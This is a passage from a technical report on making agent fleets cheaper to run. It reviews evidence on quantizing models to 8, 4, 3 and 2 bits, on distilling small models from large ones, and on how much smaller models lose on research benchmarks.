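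In *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) stopped 4-bit agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters at the first point where the 16-bit model would have acted differently, replaced that one action with the 16-bit model's, and let the 4-bit agent continue. This changed the outcome of 15.5% to 20.9% of the runs, but it caused about as many failures as it prevented. Replacing the action with one from a second 4-bit version, calibrated on different data, changed about as many outcomes. Even reversing the order of the arguments in a tool call, which had no effect on what the tool did, changed some outcomes.

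Much of the difference between a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run therefore comes from ordinary sensitivity to small changes, and a different action is often no worse. In the formula above, e should count only the steps where the 4-bit model's action is worse, which are far fewer than the steps where the two versions differ.

Some researchers hope to use high precision only for the steps that need it. *Dynamic Mixed-Precision Routing for Efficient Multi-step LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that a few critical steps decide whether a quantized agent succeeds, and trains a small classifier to run those steps at higher precision. Lyu and colleagues tried a simple rule that called the 16-bit model whenever the 4-bit model's confidence was low. The rule found steps that affected the outcome, but its net benefit was no clearer than that of choosing steps at random. In *Mix-Quant*, Lu, Chen and colleagues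 (2026) found that using 4-bit arithmetic throughout could greatly reduce agents' accuracy, but that using it only to read the input reduced accuracy little. All these methods need the higher-precision weights in memory, so they do not lower the minimum memory requirement that limits a small fleet.

### A reported collapse at 8 bits

*Towards Efficient Agents* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Quantization Trap" for research agents, and its figures contradict the others. In its table, going from 16-bit to INT8 made the model 45% faster but cut task success from 88.2% to 61.7%. The agent spent 55 seconds per task recovering from errors instead of 5, so the average task took 85 seconds instead of 50.

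The table gives the benchmark as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, but 88.2% cannot be an ordinary score on that exam. The best model scored 8% when Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, and Anthropic reported 74.2%, with tools, for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The 45 seconds of inference per task is also oddly short for an agent answering such questions, since it allows only about 1,900 tokens at 42.5 tokens a second. Lin and colleagues do not state the model, the number of tasks or the scoring rule alongside these figures. The success rate may refer to single steps, such as producing a valid tool call, or to a selection of easy questions.

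A careless recipe could still cause a loss of this size. The INT8 in the table probably applies to the activations, which are harder to round, as well as to the weights. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations lost 17 to 18 points on single-answer tests under the standard AWQ or GPTQ settings, but only about 2 points with a recipe designed for the model. The 8-bit agents tested by Jang and colleagues and by García-Carrasco and colleagues showed no general collapse. The "Quantization Trap" also shares two authors with *QuantClaw*, which found much smaller losses at 4 bits. The "Quantization Trap" figures are therefore weak evidence about 8-bit agents in general, but they are a reason to test a quantized model before running a fleet on it.

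### Longer answers, loops and the limit near 3 bits

A quantized model may also write more tokens for the same task, which offsets part of the hardware saving. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, measured this in five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. With 4-bit weights, or with everything at 8 bits, answers stayed about as long as before. More aggressive rounding made them longer and less accurate. The table shows results for the smallest model on competition mathematics. The last column is the length divided by the accuracy, which gives the tokens needed per correct answer.

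| Version | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 85.6% | 5,200 | 6,100 |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 71.6% | 6,800 | 9,500 |
| 4-bit weights, activations and context cache | 66.4% | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 47.0% | 23,400 | 50,000 |

Going from 4-bit to 3-bit weights lets a chip read them at most a third faster. Even with GPTQ, this model needed over 50% more tokens per correct answer at 3 bits, so it would take more hardware than at 4 bits. Larger models degraded less, and the 14-billion-parameter model lost only 4 points on average with 3-bit AWQ.

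In the worst case, the smallest model with 3-bit AWQ had found the right answer and then abandoned it in 52% of its errors, compared with 26% at 16 bits. The model began new lines of reasoning with words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and quantization made those words more likely at points where the model was already unsure. Lotfi and colleagues lowered the scores of 50 such words during generation. This shortened answers by 12% to 23% on average and usually preserved accuracy, without extra computation.

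Quantization can make a model fail to finish long answers more often. Li and colleagues' 4-bit version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did better than earlier versions on their quick test, but it reached the length limit on 12 of 191 long answers, against 3 for the original model. Most of the 12 were programming answers in which the model got stuck repeating debugging steps. After further training on long answers, the final version beat the best public recipe. A group that quantizes its own model would need to run long tasks to find such faults.

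At 2 bits, the results depend on the model. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports loops in Qwen3-8B on almost every benchmark and in Qwen3-32B mainly on hard ones. In *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), a sparse model with 30 billion parameters hesitated and looped more at 2 bits than at 4, though its answers were hardly longer. Its accuracy on 40 mathematics problems fell from 65% to 50%. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) found no loops in a model with 122 billion parameters at either 4 or 2 bits, but the model did loop when three quarters of its experts were also removed.

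The precision limit for small agents lies between 3 and 2 bits. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 11 billion parameters at six precisions from 8 bits to 2, on 67 tasks with Polish instructions and weather tools. When precision dropped from 3 bits to 2, the success rate fell from 71.6% to 4.5% for the 11-billion model, from 46.3% to 14.9% for the 7-billion model, and from 22.4% to 1.5% for the 8-billion model. The 11-billion model mostly failed by inventing an answer at its first step without calling the tools it needed, while the 7-billion model wrote at length and then failed. An earlier version of the test placed the sharp drop between 4 and 3 bits, but only because it marked correctly calculated answers as wrong when the model had rounded an intermediate result.

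### Models trained at 4 bits

All these tests used models whose weights were rounded after training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 instead went through post-training with 4-bit expert weights. If rounding made DeepSeek's model loop or call the wrong tool, that would have lowered its reward, and training would have discouraged the behavior.

This should make such models more reliable as agents than models rounded after training, but that is an inference from the method. Testing it would require producing a second copy of the same model with 16-bit post-training, which would be expensive. The question matters less to a group that wants to run a fleet, because the developers' published scores come from the 4-bit model and already include any loss from rounding. Quantizing the model further would remove this protection, because its weights have adapted to the 4-bit values and not to coarser ones.

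### Large models and research tasks

Few of these tests use research tasks or models above 50 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues ran the only agent test with models that large, and its tasks are short. The other agent tests use models with at most 35 billion parameters, mostly to serve customers, process orders or solve programming problems. None of the tests here covers a large 4-bit agent running experiments for days.

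Losses at 4 bits seem to shrink as models grow, both in agents and on single-answer tests, so a model with a trillion parameters probably loses less than the 30-billion-parameter models above. The number of steps also seems to matter less than the simple formula suggests, because agents repair many of their errors. In the runs of Jang and colleagues, the 4-bit error rate stayed between 1.3 and 2.0 times the 16-bit rate from the first turns to the last, so the harm did not build up as the text grew longer. But those conversations averaged only 16 to 18 turns, and a research task could be ten times as long.

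Running at 4 bits may save accelerator time even in the worst result. With two failed calls allowed, Gemma-4-31B would have succeeded in about 57% of episodes at 16 bits and 40% at 4 bits, so it would need 1.4 times as many attempts per solved task at 4 bits. If each of those attempts takes half the accelerator time, a solved task still takes 30% less time. This holds only when the agent or a checker can tell that an attempt has failed, which is often hard in research.

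## Distillation: training a small model to imitate a large one

Sparse experts and 4-bit weights reduce the work of running a model but leave its total number of parameters unchanged. A group whose hardware can't hold all those parameters needs a smaller model. Small models trained only on ordinary text do much worse than large ones, and distillation closes part of the gap by training the small model, the *student*, to imitate a large *teacher*. The three main forms of distillation differ in where the training text comes from and what the teacher supplies.

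### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The modern form of distillation comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. An ordinary training example contains only the right answer, but a teacher assigns a probability to every possible answer. If it gives high probabilities to several labels for one image, the image probably lies near the boundary between them, as Cho and Hariharan (2019) explain in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*. A student that matches all the probabilities also learns which labels the image lies between.

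A trained model often puts nearly all its probability on one answer, which hides the differences among the rest. Hinton and colleagues therefore flatten the probabilities with a *temperature* τ. If the teacher's score for answer k is s_k, the flattened probability is

p_k = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

Raising the temperature τ from 1 to 2 flattens the teacher's probabilities for scores of 5, 3 and 1 from 87%, 12% and 2% to 67%, 24% and 9%. Training brings the student's probabilities, computed at the same temperature, closer to the teacher's. A second, smaller term rewards the student for the correct answer. Since a small model usually cannot match the teacher exactly, this term pushes its errors toward the correct answer. The corrections from the flattened probabilities shrink in proportion to 1/τ², so the method multiplies them by τ² to keep the two terms in balance.

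A language model's possible answers are all the tokens in its vocabulary, and the comparison takes place at every position in a text. The two models must therefore divide text into the same tokens.

### Training on the teacher's text

The simplest form uses only what the teacher writes. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, describe the usual procedure for reasoning problems. The teacher writes out its reasoning and answer for each problem, and the developers discard the solutions with wrong answers. They then train the student to make the remaining text more probable, by minimizing

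L = −Σ log P_student(reasoning and answer | problem)

This works with a closed model that customers can only query, and it doesn't matter whether the two models use the same tokens.

The weakness of this form is that the student is trained only on situations the teacher got into. Suppose a student agent deletes a file it needs, a mistake the teacher never made. No training example covers what to do next, so the next step is also more likely to be wrong, and the errors compound. In the earlier formula for long tasks, such a student has a smaller r, the fraction of its errors that it repairs.

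### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher corrects it:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and, at each position, computes its own probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities at each position toward the teacher's.

The student therefore gets corrections in the situations that its own mistakes lead to. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, give the standard objective:

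L = E[ Σ_t KL(p_t ‖ q_t) ], where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p_t and q_t are the student's and teacher's probabilities at position t, v runs over the tokens in the vocabulary, and E is the average over prompts and the student's answers. The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. This is the *reverse* KL because it weights each token by the student's probability, whereas the forward KL weights it by the teacher's.

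For example, suppose an agent's test has just failed and only three next words are possible.

| Next word | Student p | Teacher q | p · log(p/q) | Feedback, log(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| retry | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.66 | −1.10 |
| read | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.25 | +0.85 |
| stop | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column adds up to a divergence of 0.405. The method that needs the least computation uses only the word the student wrote. If it wrote "retry", the negative feedback lowers that word's probability, and if it wrote "read", the positive feedback raises it. The average over many answers gives the same divergence as the full calculation, but each sample is noisy.

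Comparing probabilities over the whole vocabulary gives more information per token but takes much more memory. With 100,000 possible tokens at 2 bytes each, the teacher's probabilities for a 10,000-token answer take up 2 GB. A common compromise is to compare only the student's highest-ranked tokens, such as its top 16.

Matching probabilities and on-policy distillation both need the teacher's probabilities for text it did not write. Most developers of closed models do not share these probabilities, so in practice both methods require access to the teacher's weights.

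| Form | Who writes the text | What the teacher supplies | Teacher's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Anyone | Probabilities for every token | Usually needed |
| Training on the teacher's text | The teacher | Text | Not needed |
| On-policy distillation | The student | Probabilities for the student's text | Usually needed |

### Merging specialists and shrinking a model

Developers also use distillation to combine several specialist models into one. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training a separate specialist for each of several areas, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each started from the same base model and received supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, in its own area. DeepSeek then used the specialists as teachers to train a single model by on-policy distillation. This model needs as many accelerators as each specialist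 did because it is the same size, and distillation saves a fleet hardware only if the student is smaller than the teacher.

The models distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 show how much a student can shrink and what it loses. DeepSeek made them by training dense versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, in four sizes on text generated by R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the distilled models' scores on the mathematics tests AIME and MATH and the science test GPQA.

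| Model | Active parameters | Arithmetic per token, R1 = 1 | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion student | 32 billion | 0.86 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14-billion student | 14 billion | 0.38 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7-billion student | 7 billion | 0.19 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion student | 1.5 billion | 0.04 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

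The largest student saves mostly memory. At 8 bits per weight, R1's 671 billion parameters need nine H100s, while the 32-billion-parameter student fits on one. But R1 is a sparse model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the student does only 14% less arithmetic per token. The number of GPUs a large fleet needs depends on speed, so this student would save few of them. The student is built on Qwen2.5, which doesn't compress its context memory as R1 does, so the memory saving is smaller for agents that work with long texts.

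The 1.5-billion-parameter student does 4% of R1's arithmetic per token and scores 36% as high on AIME. If its answers are as long as R1's, it needs about a ninth as much arithmetic per correct answer as R1. That saving applies only to problems the student sometimes solves, and its scores fall fastest on the harder tests.

### Learning from a much stronger teacher

A better teacher does not always produce a better student, a problem known as the *capacity gap*. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reviews earlier work on this, in which researchers found that very capable teachers can make a student worse and tried placing a medium-sized teacher between the two.

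Kajitsuka and colleagues re-examined two 2025 studies that reported a capacity gap in students trained on a teacher's written reasoning. Those studies compared distilled students with one another but not with the same students before distillation. The team added this comparison for Qwen2.5 students with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on about 5,000 worked solutions. On five mathematics benchmarks, distillation made most of the students worse, whichever teacher they had. The students had already learned a lot of mathematics in their original training, and the new examples may have disrupted that knowledge.

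The team then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were on average at least 30 points ahead of the students. It counted a task as showing a capacity gap if the smallest students learned more from the weaker teacher and that teacher's advantage shrank or reversed in larger students. The last column gives the average accuracy of students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters over the 15 tasks.

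| Teachers compared | Tasks where distillation reliably helped | Of these, tasks with a capacity gap | Students' accuracy, by teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 72 billion parameters | 11 of 15 | 8 of 11 | 67.5% and 68.0% |
| Short and long reasoning, both 32 billion | 10 of 15 | 2 of 10 | 68.1% and 69.1% |

A teacher five times as large improved the students by only half a point on average. It helped much more on tasks where it was far better than the smaller teacher. On a task that involved completing sequences of brackets, the larger teacher solved 90 of the training problems and the smaller one solved 49, and the larger teacher's students scored 18.5 points higher on average. The difference fell to 3.3 points when both groups learned only from problems that both teachers had solved, so the stronger teacher helped mainly by producing more correct examples.

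The evidence on training students with long reasoning is mixed. On a counting task, a 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy fell from 82% to 53% after training on short reasoning and to 40% after training on long reasoning. On an arithmetic task, a 0.5-billion-parameter student's accuracy rose from 27% to 62% with short reasoning and to 83% with long reasoning. Most of these results come from single runs on about 100 test questions, so the figures for individual tasks are uncertain.

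### Why on-policy distillation stalls

On-policy distillation also has limits. In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained students of three sizes, first on written solutions and then on feedback from the teacher, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics competitions, where the teacher scored 67.1%.

| Student | After written solutions | After on-policy distillation | With the team's improved method |
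|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 20.1% | 20.9% | 22.9% |
| 4 billion | 47.0% | 50.8% | 52.2% |
| 8 billion | 52.9% | 58.1% | 59.7% |

The smallest student gained less than a point and still scored less than a third as much as the teacher. Size explains only part of the gap, because even the student as large as the teacher ended 7 points behind it.

One cause is that reverse KL gives the student little or no push toward tokens it almost never writes. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the change in a token's probability after the student writes it is roughly proportional to p(1 − p)² times the feedback, where p is the student's probability for that token. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6, the change is about 0.14 times the learning rate when the student gives it 0.2, and about 0.04 times when the student gives it 0.01. At 0.01, the student also writes the token only a twentieth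 as often, so it learns the token about 70 times more slowly. The team's improved method switches to forward KL where the student gives too little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens, which makes each training step up to 7% slower.

Corrections at different positions also interfere with one another because they all change the same weights. When each update covered a single position, the probability of the student's token almost always moved in the direction of the feedback, but with ordinary updates covering many positions, it did so only about half the time.

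A small mismatch between student and teacher can ruin a training run. In one experiment, the two models used different special markers to end their answers. Training suppressed the student's marker, but the student hardly learned the teacher's, so its answers grew longer and began to repeat themselves. Standard measures still showed close agreement between the models, because the teacher also tended to repeat itself when it continued a repetitive text. Giving both models the same marker solved the problem.

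Li, Zuo and colleagues found that the teacher's outputs must also contain something new to the student. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it to imitate a 7-billion-parameter model that scored slightly higher. The small model lost all its gains from reinforcement learning. The teacher came from the same family as the student's earlier version, and the student had copied the teacher's older way of reasoning. Distillation worked much better with a teacher that had gone through further reinforcement learning.

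The researchers also found that the teacher's feedback becomes less reliable later in an answer, and they doubt that current methods will work for long agent tasks. This weakness matters more for research agents than the mathematics scores do, because the student must still choose well after hundreds of its own steps.

In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined how much a student could gain if it learned perfectly. They had a 1.7-billion-parameter student solve mathematics problems while a 4-billion-parameter teacher replaced some of its tokens. The two models preferred different tokens at 14% of positions. The student solved 28.4% of the problems without help and 74.5% with about 408 replacements per answer, close to the teacher's 76.9%. This method doesn't save hardware, because both models have to run for every token.

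After on-policy distillation, the student agreed with the teacher at only 35.5% of the positions where they had differed, and it had new disagreements equal to 12.9% of the original number. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reports the same kind of plateau, where training stops reducing the divergence while a large mismatch remains.

### Distilling agents

An agent's skill lies in its actions as well as its answers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues, distinguishes three places to store what a student model learns from a teacher: the student's weights, reusable items such as written instructions and tools, and the program that runs the agent.

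SWE-agent-LM-32B, from 2025, started as a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters and learned from records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, repairing software. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) compared the action sequences of ten coding agents. On a measure where 0 means identical habits, the student's divergence from its teacher was 0.25, about half the usual distance between two models. Both had an unusual tendency to create a file and then immediately run a test. Such habits can help an agent, but the comparison does not show whether the student chooses the right repair as often as the teacher.

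Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026), in *D-Skill*, put the lessons in text instead of weights:

1. The teacher and the student each try the same tasks.
2. A capable model compares the two records of each task and writes up to three lessons about what the student should change or keep.
3. A second model call merges the lessons into one document.
4. The student reads the document whenever it works on a new task.

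On SpreadsheetBench-Verified, a set of spreadsheet-editing tasks, the student, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, improved from 25.3% to 69.7%. The teacher, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 78.5%, so the document closed about 84% of the gap. Each task cost 8.3 times less than with the teacher, or about 7.4 times less per solved task because the student fails more often. These figures use list prices, which may not reflect the difference in hardware.

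The size of this gain depends on how the researchers created the gap between teacher and student. They strengthened the teacher with an existing set of written instructions and removed them before the comparison, but much of the teacher's lead may have come from procedures that are easy to write down. Chess puzzles are a cleaner test. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 41.2% to 52.5% with a document of lessons from Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet scored 56.2%, so the document closed 75% of the gap.

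Written lessons were also competitive with changing the weights. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open sparse model, on the same teacher records. It scored 49.5% to 55.5% after one pass through the spreadsheet tasks and 54% to 72% after up to five, compared with 75.5% with the written lessons. But written lessons cannot give the student abilities it lacks, such as deeper calculation, and writing good ones takes a strong model. When the student compared the chess records itself, the lessons closed only 39% to 48% of the gap, instead of 88%.

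### The cost of distilling

The main computing work in distillation happens only once, when the teacher writes or scores text and the student trains on it. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens of text. At 1,000 output tokens a second per chip, the teacher would need 46 H100-days to write that much. At the usual 6 operations per active parameter per token, training a 32-billion-parameter student on the text once takes 7.7 × 10^20 operations, or about 27 days on an H100 running at a third of its peak speed. The total is about 73 H100-days, or less than five days on 16 H100s.

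A small fleet that switches from R1 to the 32-billion-parameter student frees eight of its nine H100s, so the distillation pays for itself in about nine days. Each extra training pass would add about three days to that, and a failed run or reinforcement learning after distillation would add much more. Li, Hou and colleagues cite reports that on-policy distillation reaches the accuracy of reinforcement learning at about a tenth of the cost.

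D-Skill costs far less. Writing the document for 99 spreadsheet tasks cost $3.28, and the student then saved about 2.6 cents on each new task. The savings cover that cost after about 130 tasks, or about 250 if the group also has to pay for the teacher's and student's attempts at the 99 training tasks. A research fleet would have to repeat the process for each type of work, and its longer tasks would make the records more expensive to produce and compare.

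### Learning from rivals' models

Because distillation is cheap, a developer with little compute might be able to reach the frontier by distilling other companies' models. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, 25 times the amount used to distill R1.

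Several facts suggest that this could make up for much of the missing compute:

- On GPQA, the students of R1 matched models trained with several times as much computation, and on MATH the saving was much larger.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models that taught them, yet human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.
- Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also used other techniques, so distillation can account for at most part of this saving.

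However, the saving is much smaller on GPQA than on MATH, which suggests the gains depend on what the developers train for. Small distilled models often recall fewer facts, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller kept all of the teacher's abilities. Reasoning in many different environments probably still requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which takes compute that these developers lack. The leading companies can also limit access to their best models by reserving them for selected customers or for themselves.

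Hiding the teacher's reasoning gives only partial protection against distillation. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that student models still gained some ability from summaries of that reasoning, and concluded that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but does not close it. This is consistent with DeepSeek's assessment of its own model in *DeepSeek-V4*, which puts V4-Pro's reasoning about 3 to 6 months behind the leading closed models. It is unknown how much of V4-Pro's performance comes from other companies' models, since DeepSeek also developed its own methods and trained a very large model. Anyone can download V4-Pro, so a group that only wants to run a fleet can distill an open model with full access to its weights.

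## What smaller models lose on research work

Distillation raises a small model's scores, but the model reduces the hardware a fleet needs only if it can still do the research. DeepSeek's two V4 models give the clearest comparison by size. V4-Pro has 5.6 times as many total parameters as V4-Flash and 3.8 times as many active ones.

### V4-Flash and V4-Pro

*DeepSeek-V4* describes the same overall design and post-training method for Flash and Pro. DeepSeek trained Flash on 32 trillion tokens of text and Pro on 33 trillion. It trained Flash, the smaller model, separately rather than distilling it from Pro, so the comparison mostly shows the effect of size. A model distilled from Pro could do better or worse than Flash. The table gives scores in percent at maximum reasoning effort, the setting that allows the longest reasoning.

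| Test | Type of task | Flash | Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 | Competition mathematics | 94.8 | 95.2 | 0.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 79.0 | 80.6 | 1.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 91.6 | 93.5 | 1.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 88.1 | 90.1 | 2.0 |
| Toolathlon | Tasks that use many tools | 47.8 | 51.8 | 4.0 |
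| Apex | Very hard mathematics | 33.0 | 38.3 | 5.3 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 73.2 | 83.4 | 10.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Long tasks on a command line | 56.9 | 67.9 | 11.0 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 34.1 | 57.9 | 23.8 |

Research needs both knowledge and long chains of good choices, and Flash trails Pro on both. It is furthest behind on factual questions, as expected from its smaller total number of parameters. It also trails by 10 or 11 points on the two tests in which an agent must take many steps and choose well at each one. Flash nearly matches Pro on problems that state most of what the solver needs and have a checkable answer.

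A search tool does not make up for the missing knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools raised Flash's score by 10.3 points and Pro's by 10.5, so the gap barely changed. On BrowseComp, where the agent also has a search tool, Flash still failed 1.6 times as often as Pro.

The small gap on SWE-bench Verified may reflect the test's limits more than the models' abilities. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 all scored between 80.2% and 80.8%, in the same range as Pro, so the test probably no longer separates good models from better ones. On GDPval-AA, which ranks models by comparing their work on professional tasks, Pro was rated 1554 and Flash 1395. Under the standard Elo formula, Pro's work would win about 71% of comparisons between the two.

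All these scores are for the preview versions of April 2026. DeepSeek has since released a version of Flash labelled 0731, so the gap may have changed. *RECLAIM* (2026), a study of whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, lists that version in its references.

### More reasoning for the smaller model

A group could try to make up for a smaller model by letting it reason longer. DeepSeek tested both models without reasoning and at two levels of reasoning effort, "high" and "max".

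| Test | Flash, none | Flash, high | Flash, max | Pro, none | Pro, high | Pro, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apex | 1.0 | 19.1 | 33.0 | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 8.1 | 29.4 | 34.8 | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| BrowseComp | – | 53.5 | 73.2 | – | 80.4 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 49.1 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Flash at maximum effort beats Pro at high effort on Apex and is level with it on Humanity's Last Exam. More effort also helps Flash a great deal on BrowseComp, but Flash still scores below Pro at high effort.

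Terminal-Bench shows the opposite pattern. Flash at maximum effort scores lower than Pro without reasoning, and going from high to maximum effort adds only 0.3 points. The test has only 89 tasks, but Pro leads by 7 to 11 points at every effort level, so the gap is probably not due to chance. Terminal-Bench is also the closest of these tests to running experiments, because it involves command-line work.

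### Tasks from DeepSeek's own engineers

DeepSeek also built a benchmark from its own research and development work. More than 50 engineers contributed about 200 difficult tasks, which included adding features, fixing bugs, restructuring code and diagnosing faults in software such as PyTorch and CUDA. Each task came with its original code, a working environment and a human-written scoring guide. DeepSeek kept 30 tasks after what it calls "rigorous quality filtering".

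DeepSeek tested three sizes of Claude model on them, but not Flash. Anthropic sells Haiku, Sonnet and Opus as its small, medium and large models but does not publish their parameter counts.

| Model | Pass rate | Tasks passed, of 30 | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 4 | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 14 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum effort | 67% | 20 | 1.5 |
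| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 21 | 1.4 |

Haiku needs more than five times as many attempts per success as Opus, so it saves hardware only if each attempt uses less than a fifth as much. In practice each attempt would have to use even less, because Haiku would probably never solve some of the 26 tasks it failed.

With 30 tasks, each score is uncertain by up to about 18 points either way. The one-task difference between Pro and Opus is too small to be meaningful, but the ten-task difference between Haiku and Sonnet is unlikely to be luck. The choice of tasks is a larger concern. DeepSeek's staff chose them from their own code and DeepSeek filtered them, so the set may favour its own model. The tasks are well-defined engineering jobs and don't include deciding which experiment to run.

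In a survey of 85 DeepSeek developers and researchers who had used Pro for their daily coding, 52% said it was ready to be their main coding model and 39% leaned towards yes. They also reported trivial mistakes and misreadings of vague prompts. Vague instructions are normal in research, but benchmarks with a scoring guide for each task mostly leave them out.

### Machine-learning competitions

MLE-Bench Lite tests a larger part of the research process. In each of its 22 past Kaggle competitions, an agent must prepare data, train models and submit predictions. Agents earn medals by the standards of the human contest. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave each agent 12 hours, up to 3,000 steps and one Nvidia H200 for its experiments. The second and third columns of the table show results with the team's own agent program, and the last column shows results with a general coding program,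 either Claude Code or Codex.

| Model | Beat the median human | Won a medal | Won a medal, other program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 62.1% | 37.9% | 42.4% |
| Ornith-1.5-35B-A3B | 57.6% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Nex-N2.5-mini | 66.7% | 47.0% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86.4% | 63.6% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 95.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.9% | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| MLExpert | 84.8% | 72.7% | 69.7% |

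The first three models each have 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. With the team's program, they won medals in 38% to 47% of the competitions, while the six larger models the team tested won medals in 64% to 77%. One competition is worth 4.5 percentage points, and changing the agent program moved one model's score by almost 14 points. The order within each group is therefore uncertain, but the gap between the groups is large enough to be real.

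The exception is MLExpert, a further-trained version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that matched Kimi K3, which has about 35 times as many active parameters. Du and colleagues first trained it on records of stronger models at work, a form of distillation. They then used reinforcement learning on past Kaggle competitions, with a reward after every experiment that ranged from −1 for code that crashed to about 2 for a gold medal. They excluded training tasks that overlapped with the test.

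A small model can therefore match a very large one on a type of research task that gives a score after every experiment. MLExpert also improved on three other kinds of task, including algorithm design, all with measurable results. The method depends on the score, which the developers needed to select good records and assign rewards.

### Research without a checkable answer

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied both kinds of work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, on tasks with checkable answers, the length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, measured by the time a skilled person needs.

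Progress on judgment is harder to see. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model from a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". METR had few such tasks, and most of its human completion times are estimates.

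METR compared generations of leading models and did not include small ones. But if a small model performs like the leading models of about a year ago, it would probably still fall clearly short of the standard for this task.

Results also vary widely by type of work within a laboratory. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents succeed on 79% of checks on training runs and complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software. A smaller model would probably do even worse on those coding tasks, since Flash trailed Pro by 11 points on long command-line work.

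### Arithmetic per solved task

The measure that matters for a fleet is the computation per solved task, c/p. Flash does 49/13, or about 3.8, times less arithmetic per token than Pro. At the Terminal-Bench success rates, and with equally long attempts, the saving per solved task is

3.8 × 56.9/67.9 ≈ 3.2

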